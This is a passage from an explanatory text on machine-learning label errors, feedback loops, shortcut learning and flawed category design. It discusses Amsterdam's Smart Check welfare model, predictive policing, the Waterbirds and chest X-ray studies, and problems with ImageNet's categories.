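In practice, a label can fall between a decision and an outcome. In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. Caseworkers already did this, but in more than half of the investigations, investigators found nothing wrong. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, so the city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and to find problems in a higher proportion of them. It also wanted to avoid repeating a national scandal in which an algorithm had helped brand parents as fraudsters.

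The city took many precautions, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). It chose a type of model whose calculations people can inspect and limited it to 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that could stand in for such traits, such as postcodes. It also gave the model and its documentation to Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, and ran the journalists' tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing.

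The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. Each case was labelled "investigation-worthy" or not, a distinction the city admitted was open to interpretation. The label was partly an outcome, since an investigation had taken place, and partly a caseworker's opinion, so Rambachan and Roth's theory does not predict whether the model would inherit the caseworkers' biases or reverse them.

In 2022, the city first tested the model by running it on recent applications and having experts re-examine those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports, this first model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

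| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Investigation-worthy according to the labels | 47% | 60% |

The city judged fairness by the second row, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by that measure and by the false positive rate, but harsher on Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate. As with COMPAS, the measures disagree partly because the two groups' recorded base rates differ, and nobody can tell from these figures how much of that difference was real.

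The city also measured the errors of its caseworkers, which few institutions do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the model's pattern. Bias reversal could explain this. If caseworkers investigated Dutch applicants on weaker grounds, fewer of those investigations would find a problem, and the model would learn that Dutch applicants were lower risk. But the same pattern would appear if non-Dutch applicants really made more errors, or if investigators judged their cases more severely.

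### What a score of 0.56 means for ordinary applicants

Smart Check flagged every application with a score above 0.56. More than half of its training cases were investigation-worthy, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of the people they normally dealt with, so a given score does not mean the same thing for both groups.

The correction uses odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, says that the odds for a case equal the odds in the population multiplied by the strength of the evidence in its features:

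1. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27.
2. If half the training cases were positive, the odds in that population were 1, so the features contributed a factor of 1.27.
3. If 7 percent of ordinary applications are positive, the odds there are 0.07/0.93, or 0.075.
4. Multiplying 0.075 by 1.27 gives 0.096, and converting these odds back gives 0.096/1.096, or about 9 percent.

An application at the threshold was therefore only slightly more likely than average to deserve investigation. The city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94 to flag only applications whose actual chance of deserving investigation was at least 56 percent.

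This calculation assumes that the two populations differ only in their proportion of positive cases, so cases worth investigating must have the same mix of features in both, and so must the others. That is doubtful, because caseworkers had chosen the training cases for looking suspicious, and even the sound ones may have looked unlike an ordinary sound application. Also, 7 percent is the share that caseworkers flagged. The true rate is unknown and could be lower, since many investigations find nothing, or higher, since caseworkers miss some errors. The city's Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, put fraud at about 3 percent of applications. At that rate, a score of 0.56 falls to about 4 percent, and at a rate of 15 percent it falls to 18 percent.

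### The reweighting and the pilot

To reduce the bias against migrants, the city changed how much each training example counted. It gave investigation-worthy applicants less weight if they had a non-Western nationality and more if they had a Western one, and did the reverse for applicants who were not investigation-worthy. Suppose 60 applicants in a group of 100 are labelled investigation-worthy. If each of the 60 counts as five sixths of an example and each of the other 40 as one and a quarter, both sets add up to 50. If the model has no other information about the applicants, the group's score falls from 0.60 to 0.50, which is below the threshold.

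This treats the recorded difference between groups as an error to be removed. In the city's tests, it made Western and non-Western applicants about equally likely to be wrongly flagged. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The model seemed to be 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

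The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better than they were at finding applications that deserved flagging. The bias had also reversed, with Dutch applicants now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, and women 22 percent more likely than men. The city stopped the project in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000 on it.

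Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low, which fits the calculation above. A higher threshold would have produced fewer flags, but the low threshold doesn't explain why the bias changed direction. The reweighting may have overcorrected. The city had set the weights using people who had already been investigated, and the difference between nationalities may have been smaller among ordinary applicants than in that group. Overcorrection can't easily explain the change for men and women, since the city had not tried to correct the model for gender.

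The gap may have been partly due to chance. If the pilot had covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model had wrongly flagged 165 women and 135 men, women's risk would have been 22 percent higher. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. A longer pilot could have settled the question, and the project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months. The city instead went back to using caseworkers alone, though its own analysis had found that their errors fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals.

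### Rotterdam's earlier model

Rotterdam took fewer precautions when it ranked every welfare recipient in the city from 2017 to 2021, using a model built with the consultancy Accenture. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its training data, and found that the model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The city referred people in the top tenth of the ranking for investigation, and investigated about 1,000 of them a year on average.

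Rotterdam's training data, like Amsterdam's, contained only people whom the city had already investigated. The label "fraud" included unintentional rule violations. In the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50 percent better than choosing at random, so if random checks caught 10 offenders per 100 people, checks based on the model would catch 15. Since the training data did not represent the city's welfare recipients, even that figure may not apply to them. The city put the model on hold in 2021.

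### When a model's flags produce its next labels

Once an office uses a model to choose whom to investigate, the model influences the data available for training the next one, which creates a feedback loop. In the benefit example with correct labels, the rule flags none of the 700 applicants with steady incomes, although 70 of them made serious errors. If the office checks only flagged applications and records the rest as sound, it mislabels those 70. The next model then gives applicants with steady incomes a score of 0 instead of 0.1, and the office has no way to notice the mistake.

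Most research on such loops concerns software that predicts where crime will occur. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) combined a national health survey with a simulated population to estimate where drug users lived in Oakland, California. They found users spread fairly evenly across the city, but police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as in the areas outside them.

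The researchers gave the police records to an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold predictions to police forces. The algorithm borrows from models of earthquakes, in which each shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. It estimates the crime rate of a place at time t as

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

μ is the place's background rate, and the sum covers all earlier crimes recorded there, at times tᵢ. θ sets how much a crime raises the estimate, and ω sets how fast the effect fades. With Oakland's records, the algorithm would have sent police to Black residents' areas at about twice the rate of white residents' areas, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups. Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers would record 20 percent more crimes wherever the algorithm sent them. When they added those crimes to the data each day, the algorithm predicted a growing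 gap in crime between targeted places and others.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explained the mechanism with an urn of coloured balls. A red ball stands for a crime recorded in area A and a black ball for one in area B. Each day a police officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the corresponding area. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

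If both areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the share of red balls is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on early luck. If the rates differ even slightly, such as 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B, B's share eventually approaches 100 percent. When the urn is evenly split, A supplies 0.10/0.21 of the new balls, or 47.6 percent, which lowers its share and sends the officer there less often. Once A's share has fallen to 40 percent, it supplies only 37.7 percent.

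This effect can be very slow. In this model, the ratio of red to black balls halves only after the number of black balls has grown about 2,000-fold. With ten balls of each colour at the start and one patrol a day, this would typically take centuries. The effect is much faster when crime rates differ more and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland areas with 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day, giving each ball a 1 percent chance of being removed each day. Within 1,000 days, almost all patrols were going to the first area, which should have received 57 percent of them.

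Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they enter the records regardless of where police patrol. If the urn gives reported and discovered crimes equal weight, the formula puts A's long-run share of patrols at 46.4 percent in the example with crime rates of 10 and 11 percent, close to the correct 47.6 percent. With rates of 10 and 20 percent, A receives 26.8 percent of patrols instead of 33.3 percent. The loop is therefore strongest when police discover most of the recorded crime themselves and the areas' crime rates differ substantially.

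Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If police spend 90 percent of their days in A and 10 percent in B, the department would discard 90 percent of the crime records from A and 10 percent of those from B. With equal crime rates, both areas then contribute equally to the data. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, the corrected predictions varied considerably around the true ratio. The correction works only if officers discover crimes in proportion to how many occur, so it fails if they search people more aggressively in one area than in the other.

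### Do these loops occur in practice?

These studies are simulations, and The Markup (2021), a news outlet, notes that Lum and Isaac did not use PredPol's actual predictions. The company replied in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that it does not predict drug crime because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum answers in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that she and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys offer an independent comparison. She also argues that the simulated loop would occur even if their estimates of drug use were wrong, since extra discoveries in targeted places would distort even representative data.

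Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) make a more substantial objection in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests*. They argue that most predictive policing systems use crimes reported by victims, such as burglary, so any feedback loop would send police to places where residents call for help. They also analysed a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, an algorithm and a human analyst each mapped 20 small areas to patrol, and officers received one of the two maps at random, without knowing which. Each ethnic group's share of arrests did not differ significantly between days when officers used the algorithm's map and days when they used the analyst's.

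Arrests inside the marked areas roughly doubled on days when the algorithm chose the areas, but those areas also had more crime. Arrests per 100 crimes were similar in two divisions (5.6 with the algorithm and 7.0 with the analyst in one, 10.7 and 10.3 in the other) and lower with the algorithm in the third (8.5 and 14.9). According to The Markup's *Does Predictive Police Technology Contribute to Bias* (2020), Brantingham and Mohler founded PredPol, so they had an interest in the result.

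The trial compared the algorithm with analysts and did not examine whether arrests were biased under both. It was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. Days using the algorithm's maps alternated with days using the analysts' maps in the same divisions, so any distortion that patrols introduced into the records could have affected both sets of maps. Victims' reports are not neutral either, since residents who distrust the police may not call them. Just Tech's *Predictive Policing Is Still Racist* argues that training on such reports does not seem to make the tools less biased.

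Brantingham and colleagues expect worse results from systems trained on arrests or on crimes that police have discretion to pursue. Checks on welfare claims resemble those systems more than burglary predictions. A burgled household usually knows about the crime and can report it, but a mistake on a benefit form may stay unknown until somebody decides to check.

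## Accidental features that stand in for the category

A classifier can learn the wrong category even if every label is correct. Most photographs of cows also show grass, so a program that detects grass will label most of them correctly. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach but may find grazing sheep on an empty green hillside. Grass is a shortcut because it appears with the label in the training data but is not part of the target concept.

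Label errors can resemble shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues include Amazon's hiring tool among their examples of shortcuts because it inferred applicants' gender from the names of women's colleges. But the tool's labels were past hiring decisions, which may already have favoured men.

### Why the data do not settle the rule

Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. At least three rules could separate the two, based on shape, number of white pixels, or position. The network learned the position rule. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing once the researchers moved the objects.

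The general argument has four steps:

1. Several rules fit the training data about equally well.
2. New examples from the same source fit those rules equally well too, so neither more data nor an ordinary test can separate them.
3. The rule that training produces therefore depends on the design of the network and the training method.
4. Common designs and methods often favour a rule other than the intended one.

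Several rules fit the data exactly equally well only in artificial cases. Real datasets contain a few cows on beaches, which a rule that recognises the animal gets right and a rule that detects grass gets wrong. But a few exceptions may have little effect. With the log loss, which most designers use for classifiers, each example pushes its score towards its label with a strength equal to the gap between them. Suppose the background matches the label in 95 of 100 photographs. At the start every score is 0.5, and the pushes add up to 50. Once the network has learned the background, it gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 in 95 photographs and 0.05 in the other five, so the pushes add up to 95 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.95, or 9.5.

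Less than a fifth of the original pressure is left to make the network learn what the animals look like, and half of that comes from five photographs. A large network can also reduce this pressure by memorising those five, as the networks in Zhang and colleagues' experiments memorised random labels.

The claim about testing holds only if the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. Pictures with the objects in new positions immediately revealed the star and moon network's shortcut. But someone has to suspect a shortcut before designing a test that reveals it. Varying the size of the objects, for example, would expose a network that counts pixels but not one that uses position.

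There is good evidence that a network's design affects which features it learns. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have used the position shortcut, because it applies the same filters everywhere in an image. Other influences include the usual loss, which produces little further learning once the network has found one good predictor, and the usual training procedure, which tends to find simple functions.

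Researchers often explain this by saying that networks learn whatever is easiest, but that is circular if the only evidence that a feature is easy is that a network learned it. The explanation also doesn't match human intuition about what is easy. People recognise a cat by its outline, but standard networks classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. A better test of the explanation is to look at what a network learns first.

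### The Waterbirds experiment

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset with a known shortcut by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95 percent of waterbirds, such as gulls and ducks, appeared against water and 5 percent against land. For landbirds, the proportions were reversed. In the test set, each kind of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds, so there were enough pictures of the rare pairings to measure accuracy on them.

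They trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, on this set and repeated the experiment with two existing datasets. For one, the network had to recognise blond hair, which few of the men had. For the other, a language model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nobody" were more common in contradictions.

| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
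|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Hair colour | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Sentence pairs | 206,175 | 1,521 pairs with a negation in which the second sentence follows | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Average accuracy on Waterbirds weights each group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land made up 1.2 percent of that set, so a network could misclassify all of them and lose only 1.2 percentage points.

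All three models were at least 99.9 percent accurate on the training examples in every group. They had fitted the exceptions without learning a rule that worked for new ones. Having only 56 pictures of waterbirds on land probably contributed to this failure. But a network that relied on the bird itself could have learned to recognise waterbirds from the thousand or so pictures of them on water.

The order of learning supports the idea that the background was easier to learn. After one pass through the training set, accuracy on Waterbirds was 93.8 percent on average and 6.7 percent in the worst group, close to the 95 percent and 0 percent that a rule using only the background would score. Raising accuracy in the worst group to 60 percent took up to 300 passes.

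The experiment used models that are now old and a correlation between bird and background that the researchers created, so it shows that a shortcut can dominate a network's decisions but not how often this happens. It also measures only those decisions, and a network that decides by the background may still represent the bird internally.

### X-rays that reveal the hospital

Ordinary medical practice can also tie accidental features to a category. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2 percent of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2 percent at the NIH and 1.0 percent in Indiana. A neural network trained to identify where an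 X-ray came from was right more than 99.9 percent of the time for Mount Sinai and the NIH.

A pneumonia model trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals. Its AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within the NIH alone. The combined figure is higher because Mount Sinai supplied 91 percent of the pneumonia cases but only 20 percent of the other X-rays. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, using no information except the hospital, gives an AUC of 0.861.

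In Indiana, the model's AUC was 0.815, well below its test score of 0.931 but above the scores of models trained only on data from Mount Sinai (0.756) or the NIH (0.725). The comparison therefore shows that the shortcut inflated the test score, but it doesn't show that the shortcut made the model worse elsewhere.

A second experiment gives better evidence of harm. Zech and colleagues assembled five training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals. Five percent of the patients in every set had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

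| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did at the two hospitals and the worse it did in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because they rest on only 39 cases of pneumonia, but they fall as the gap between the two hospitals' pneumonia rates grows, whichever hospital has the higher rate.

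Technicians place a metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and the network used it to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Removing such obvious clues would probably not have helped, because when the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95 percent certainty. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports the same problem with COVID-19 X-rays, where models still relied on clues to the source after researchers had cropped the images to the lungs.

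Models trained on data from one place can still rely on accidental features. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals, and that models trained on data from a single region also did poorly elsewhere. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 against 32.8 percent). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored one set of images with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

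The labels may have contributed to the difference between hospitals. At Mount Sinai, a program took them from radiologists' reports and counted pneumonia as present even if the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. A network that recognised the hospital could therefore make use of how its cases were labelled, as well as the fact that its patients were sicker.

### The dispute over sexual orientation and faces

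In a study published in 2018, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski used 35,326 photographs from a US dating website to train a classifier to predict sexual orientation. Shown one gay and one straight person of the same sex, it correctly identified which was which 81 percent of the time for men and 71 percent for women. Human judges were correct 61 and 54 percent of the time. Wang and Kosinski argued that the classifier detected differences in facial structure, and that these differences supported a theory linking sexual orientation to hormones before birth. As evidence, they noted that the outline of the face alone gave an AUC of 0.75 for men and 0.63 for women.

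*Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* (Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell) proposed that the classifier had instead learned how people present themselves. In the paper's survey of 8,000 Americans, lesbians wore eyeshadow much less often than straight women, gay men and women wore glasses more often, and young straight men were more likely to have beards or moustaches. The paper also suggested that straight men tend to photograph themselves from slightly below, which makes the chin look larger and the nose shorter, so even the outline of a face in a photo would depend partly on the camera angle.

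The answers to seven yes/no questions about things like makeup, hair and glasses were enough to identify the lesbian in a pair of women 70 percent of the time, almost as often as the classifier did. Presentation therefore carries enough information to explain the result for women, but the classifier may not have used that information. The reply gives no comparable figure for men, for whom the classifier was more accurate.

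Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, repeated the work with 20,910 photographs from dating websites, without restricting race or country. A neural network reached an AUC of 0.68 for men and 0.77 for women. Leuner then shrank each photograph to a five-by-five grid of coloured squares, which removes the shape of the face. A simple classifier trained on these grids still reached 0.63 and 0.72. Dawei Wang (2022), in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, found that a thin border of background, or just three numbers giving the brightness of each colour, predicted orientation better than chance.

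These results weaken the argument from facial structure, because a classifier can do nearly as well without seeing it. But a network that sees the whole photograph may not rely on the same information as one that sees 25 squares. Some of Leuner's results also count against the alternative explanation. Head angle correlated only weakly with sexual orientation (at most 0.16), and the classifiers still worked for men after Leuner balanced the groups for beards or for glasses. Altering makeup, glasses, beards and camera angles did not change the predictions, but that test involved only three people.

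Leuner left open how much of the signal comes from the face. Wang and Kosinski's classifier worked better for men and Leuner's worked better for women, which is one reason to doubt a large biological component. The websites or the populations may explain this difference, since Wang and Kosinski included only white Americans. Photographs taken under standard conditions would be a more direct test. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report that human judges do no better than chance with such photographs, although a network might do better.

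Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, object more broadly that this research takes a social phenomenon out of context. In an interview published by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2021), a researcher defending such work acknowledged that facial images contain many non-biological factors, including self-presentation, image quality and head orientation.

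### Testing whether a model relies on a shortcut

The dispute was about the difference between a correlation in the data and a model's use of it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, test for each separately in text classification. A language model proposes patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation", and writes each as a short piece of code. The researchers run the code on the training data and keep patterns that predict a label in two separate samples. A language model then edits sentences to remove a pattern while keeping their meaning, and a second model checks the result. If the classifier gives the associated label a lower probability after the edit, it relied on the pattern. In a check of 100 edits, the correct label stayed the same in 94.

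They applied this to BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models trained on the same sentence pairs. Of ten patterns that predicted a label, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other, although it made the odds of contradiction ten times as high. Different models can therefore learn different shortcuts from the same data, as expected from the argument about the learner's design, and a model does not always use the strongest correlation.

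RoBERTa's advantage did not extend to every shortcut. It scored 74 percent, against BERT's 52 percent, on a test in which words shared by two sentences are misleading. Both models also learned to detect toxic comments, and their accuracy was measured separately for toxic and harmless comments about each of eight identities, such as religions or ethnic groups. RoBERTa's accuracy in its worst group was 56 percent, slightly below BERT's 59 percent. Both models relied on all ten patterns found in that dataset, six of which contained words for identities.

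In the test on film reviews, words such as those expressing praise strongly predicted a positive label, but removing them while keeping the review's meaning barely changed BERT's predictions. BERT may still have used those words, since the edited reviews expressed the same opinion through other words that BERT responded to.

The method finds only patterns that somebody can write as a yes/no test on the text, and an edit that removes one pattern may also change something else. When several patterns occurred together, the language model usually removed them all at once, so the measured effect may overstate the influence of each one.

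In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) studied sounds that often occur together. For each of five sounds, they trained one model on clips that included a companion sound, such as laughter with applause, and another on clips without it. They then tested both models on both kinds of clip. The table gives the average of the share of target clips correctly recognised and the share of other clips correctly rejected.

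| Sound and companion | Trained without companion, tested without | Trained without, tested with | Trained with, tested with | Trained with, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Dog, clock | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Bird, wind | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Car, male speech | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.58 |

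Four of the five models trained with a companion sound did significantly worse without it. The model for liquids fell by 27 points. The other clips were the same in both tests, so the whole fall came from the liquid clips, and the share of these that the model recognised must have dropped by about 54 points.

The clips with and without a companion were different recordings, so some of the differences in performance could reflect how hard the recordings were. The models trained without companions did equally well on both kinds of liquid clip, so the companion is the likely cause there. For birds, however, even the model trained without wind did worse on the clips without wind, so perhaps half of the fall in performance on birds has another cause.

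The dog model showed no sign of using the clock. Bolaños and colleagues do not establish why, but a bark may be easier to detect than ticking.

### When a correlated feature is fair evidence

None of these tests is enough on its own to determine which features a model should use. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as working on ordinary test data but failing under changed conditions. That definition covers the star's position and the bird's background, but not features that work under all conditions and are still useless.

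Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show one. A network that detects tubes could do well at any hospital with the same practice. But Zech and colleagues warn that it might miss new patients in an emergency department, who don't have tubes yet. The tube is a shortcut because it results from the diagnosis the network is supposed to make.

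For forecasts, it is more useful to ask whether a feature's relation to the outcome will hold for the people the system will judge than whether the feature belongs to the target concept. The second test works for chest tubes, but nothing on a loan application is part of repaying the loan, so every feature of a credit score would count as a shortcut. In the benefit example with correct labels, applicants with fluctuating incomes do make more serious errors, and they will probably continue to. A grey margin left by one scanner predicts errors only until the office replaces the scanner or sends other forms through it.

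The answer also depends on what the user already knows. A doctor at Mount Sinai is right to expect more pneumonia than a doctor in Indiana, so the hospital is fair evidence of a patient's risk. But the doctor already knows where she works, and she wants the network to assess the patient's lungs. For that purpose, only the AUC within her own hospital is informative, not the higher AUC across two hospitals.

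When a network classifies people by sexual orientation, glasses and makeup are shortcuts if the claim is that it reads facial structure. They are still good evidence for someone trying to find gay people on a dating website, and the threat to privacy does not depend on which features reveal a person's orientation. Dawei Wang found that masking or blurring a photograph does not reliably hide it.

A feature can also be stable and informative but unfair to use. If comments that mention a religious group are abusive more often than other comments, a classifier that uses the mention may catch more abuse. But it will also flag more harmless comments by members of the group, who can avoid this only by not mentioning their religion.

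## Categories that were flawed before any data was collected

The people who design a dataset's categories usually assume that every example belongs to exactly one category and that the input shows which one. If two categories overlap, more than one label can be right. If the categories leave some people out, no label is right for them. If a category depends on something the input does not show, such as whether a person in a photograph is a philanthropist, annotators can only guess. A category can also be insulting to the people it is applied to, which more careful labelling does not fix.

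Ordinary tests do not reveal these faults, because the test examples use the same list of categories. If a benefit office allows only "correct" and "fraudulent", for example, such a test would not show how many cases were honest mistakes.

### Animals, where experts can settle most disputes

ImageNet's full collection has about 14 million images in 21,841 categories, but most researchers use a version with 1,000 of those categories. The categories come from WordNet, a database of English words that groups synonyms and arranges them from general to specific. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) had 20 specialists check the 269 wild animal categories in the smaller version, using its 50 test images for each.

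The specialists judged 12.3 percent of the images to be wrongly labelled. Only 2 of the 50 images labelled "black-footed ferret" showed that endangered species, and almost all the others showed pet ferrets. Northcutt and colleagues put the error rate for ImageNet as a whole at 5.8 percent, but they relied on crowdworkers, who can easily make the same mistake about a ferret as the original annotator.

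The specialists also found that 11.9 percent of the categories overlap with another one, which a zoologist cannot fix by correcting labels alone. For example, ImageNet has separate categories for mongooses and meerkats, though a meerkat is a kind of mongoose. Annotators saw one category name at a time and clicked on every image that fitted it, so someone looking for mongooses was right to accept a meerkat.

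Meerkats are a species of mongoose. Suppose 60 of 100 meerkat photographs are labeled "meerkat" and 40 are labeled "mongoose", and nothing else distinguishes the two groups. The most accurate classifier outputs "meerkat" every time. Scoring it against these labels counts 40 of its answers as errors, although every label and every answer is true.

The specialists could not tell exactly which animals a further 11.5 percent of the categories were meant to cover. One category lists "hognose snake" and "sand viper" as synonyms, but they are different species. The bird name "kite" means different things in different dialects.

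The list also leaves out most animals. Of about sixty species of eagle, it includes only the bald eagle, so a classifier that must choose from the list has no correct answer for the rest. Of the 25 bird species that have their own category, 60 percent are found in the United States, which has only 8.4 percent of the world's bird species.

### The people in ImageNet

The full ImageNet had more than 2,800 categories of people. In *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen found that these included "Bad Person", "Hypocrite" and many racist and misogynistic terms. One photograph of a child in sunglasses was labeled "failure, loser", and one of a pregnant woman asleep on a plane was labeled "snob". Better annotators could not have fixed these categories, because a photograph cannot show whether someone is a failure or a snob.

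*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) describes how a team that included some of ImageNet's creators reviewed these categories in two steps. First, twelve graduate students flagged every category that was offensive, such as a slur, or sensitive, such as a religion. Crowdworkers then rated how easily each remaining category brought an image to mind, from 1 to 5. The researchers recommended training only on categories with an average rating of at least 4.

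| | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| All categories of people | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Offensive or sensitive | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Inoffensive but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Remaining | 158 | 133,697 |

Categories that photographs cannot show still had hundreds of thousands of images. Yang and colleagues explain that search engines return the most distinctive pictures for any word. A photograph does not always reveal that someone is Bahamian, but a search for "Bahamian" returns pictures of people in traditional costume, and annotators tend to answer "yes" when asked whether a picture fits. A classifier trained on these pictures can learn to recognise the costume.

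High accuracy is poor evidence that a category can be recognized by sight. Yang and colleagues trained a network on 143 of ImageNet's inoffensive categories, and it correctly classified 63.8 percent of images in the categories that were easy to picture and 53 percent in the others. But its accuracy was 89 percent for "ancient", defined as a person who lived in ancient times, because many of the images showed ancient objects. For "bridegroom" it was only 40 percent, mainly because ImageNet has another bridegroom category with a slightly different definition.

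The review also had weaknesses. "Daughter" received the top rating of 5 because most people can picture a daughter, but a photograph of one shows at most that she is female. All twelve students came from one university department, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as offensive is subjective and changes over time.

These categories probably had little direct effect on most systems trained on ImageNet, because the 1,000-category version includes only three kinds of people: scuba divers, bridegrooms and baseball players. The insults became widely known through ImageNet Roulette, a program that labelled photographs uploaded by the public. Crawford and Paglen had deliberately trained it on only the categories of people. The ImageNet team then announced that it would remove about half of the images of people. In a statement published by The Art Newspaper (2019), Crawford and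 Paglen welcomed this as a first step but questioned how far technical changes could resolve the deeper problems. Luccioni and Rolnick mention a later official version of the full dataset, intended to filter out the problematic categories.

### Emotions in posed faces

Datasets for recognising emotion often rely on posed expressions. JAFFE, released in 1998, contains photographs of ten Japanese women making faces for happiness, sadness, surprise, disgust, fear and anger, plus a neutral face. Crawford and Paglen object that the women were acting, so the photographs do not show what they felt. They add that the categories depend on the assumption that each expression corresponds to the same emotion in everyone.

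The labels may still be accurate records of the expression each woman was asked to make. The problem arises when a classifier trained on them is used to detect feelings. Suppose that, in everyday life, one person in 20 is angry, 40 percent of angry people scowl, and 10 percent of other people scowl for reasons such as concentration. Among 1,000 people, 20 of the 50 angry ones would scowl, and so would 95 of the other 950. A classifier that recognised every scowl and labelled it as anger would be right in only 20 of 115 cases, or 17 percent, and would miss the 30 angry people who did not scowl.

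To find out how often angry people scowl, researchers need evidence of anger that does not come from people's faces. More posed photographs would not improve these figures.

### Gender classifiers with two answers

Programs that guess gender from a face usually offer two answers, which leaves out people who are neither men nor women. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) examined 58 papers on such programs, published between 1995 and 2017. Of these papers, 94.8 percent treated gender as having two categories, 72.4 percent treated it as unchangeable, and 60.3 percent treated it as a matter of physical features.

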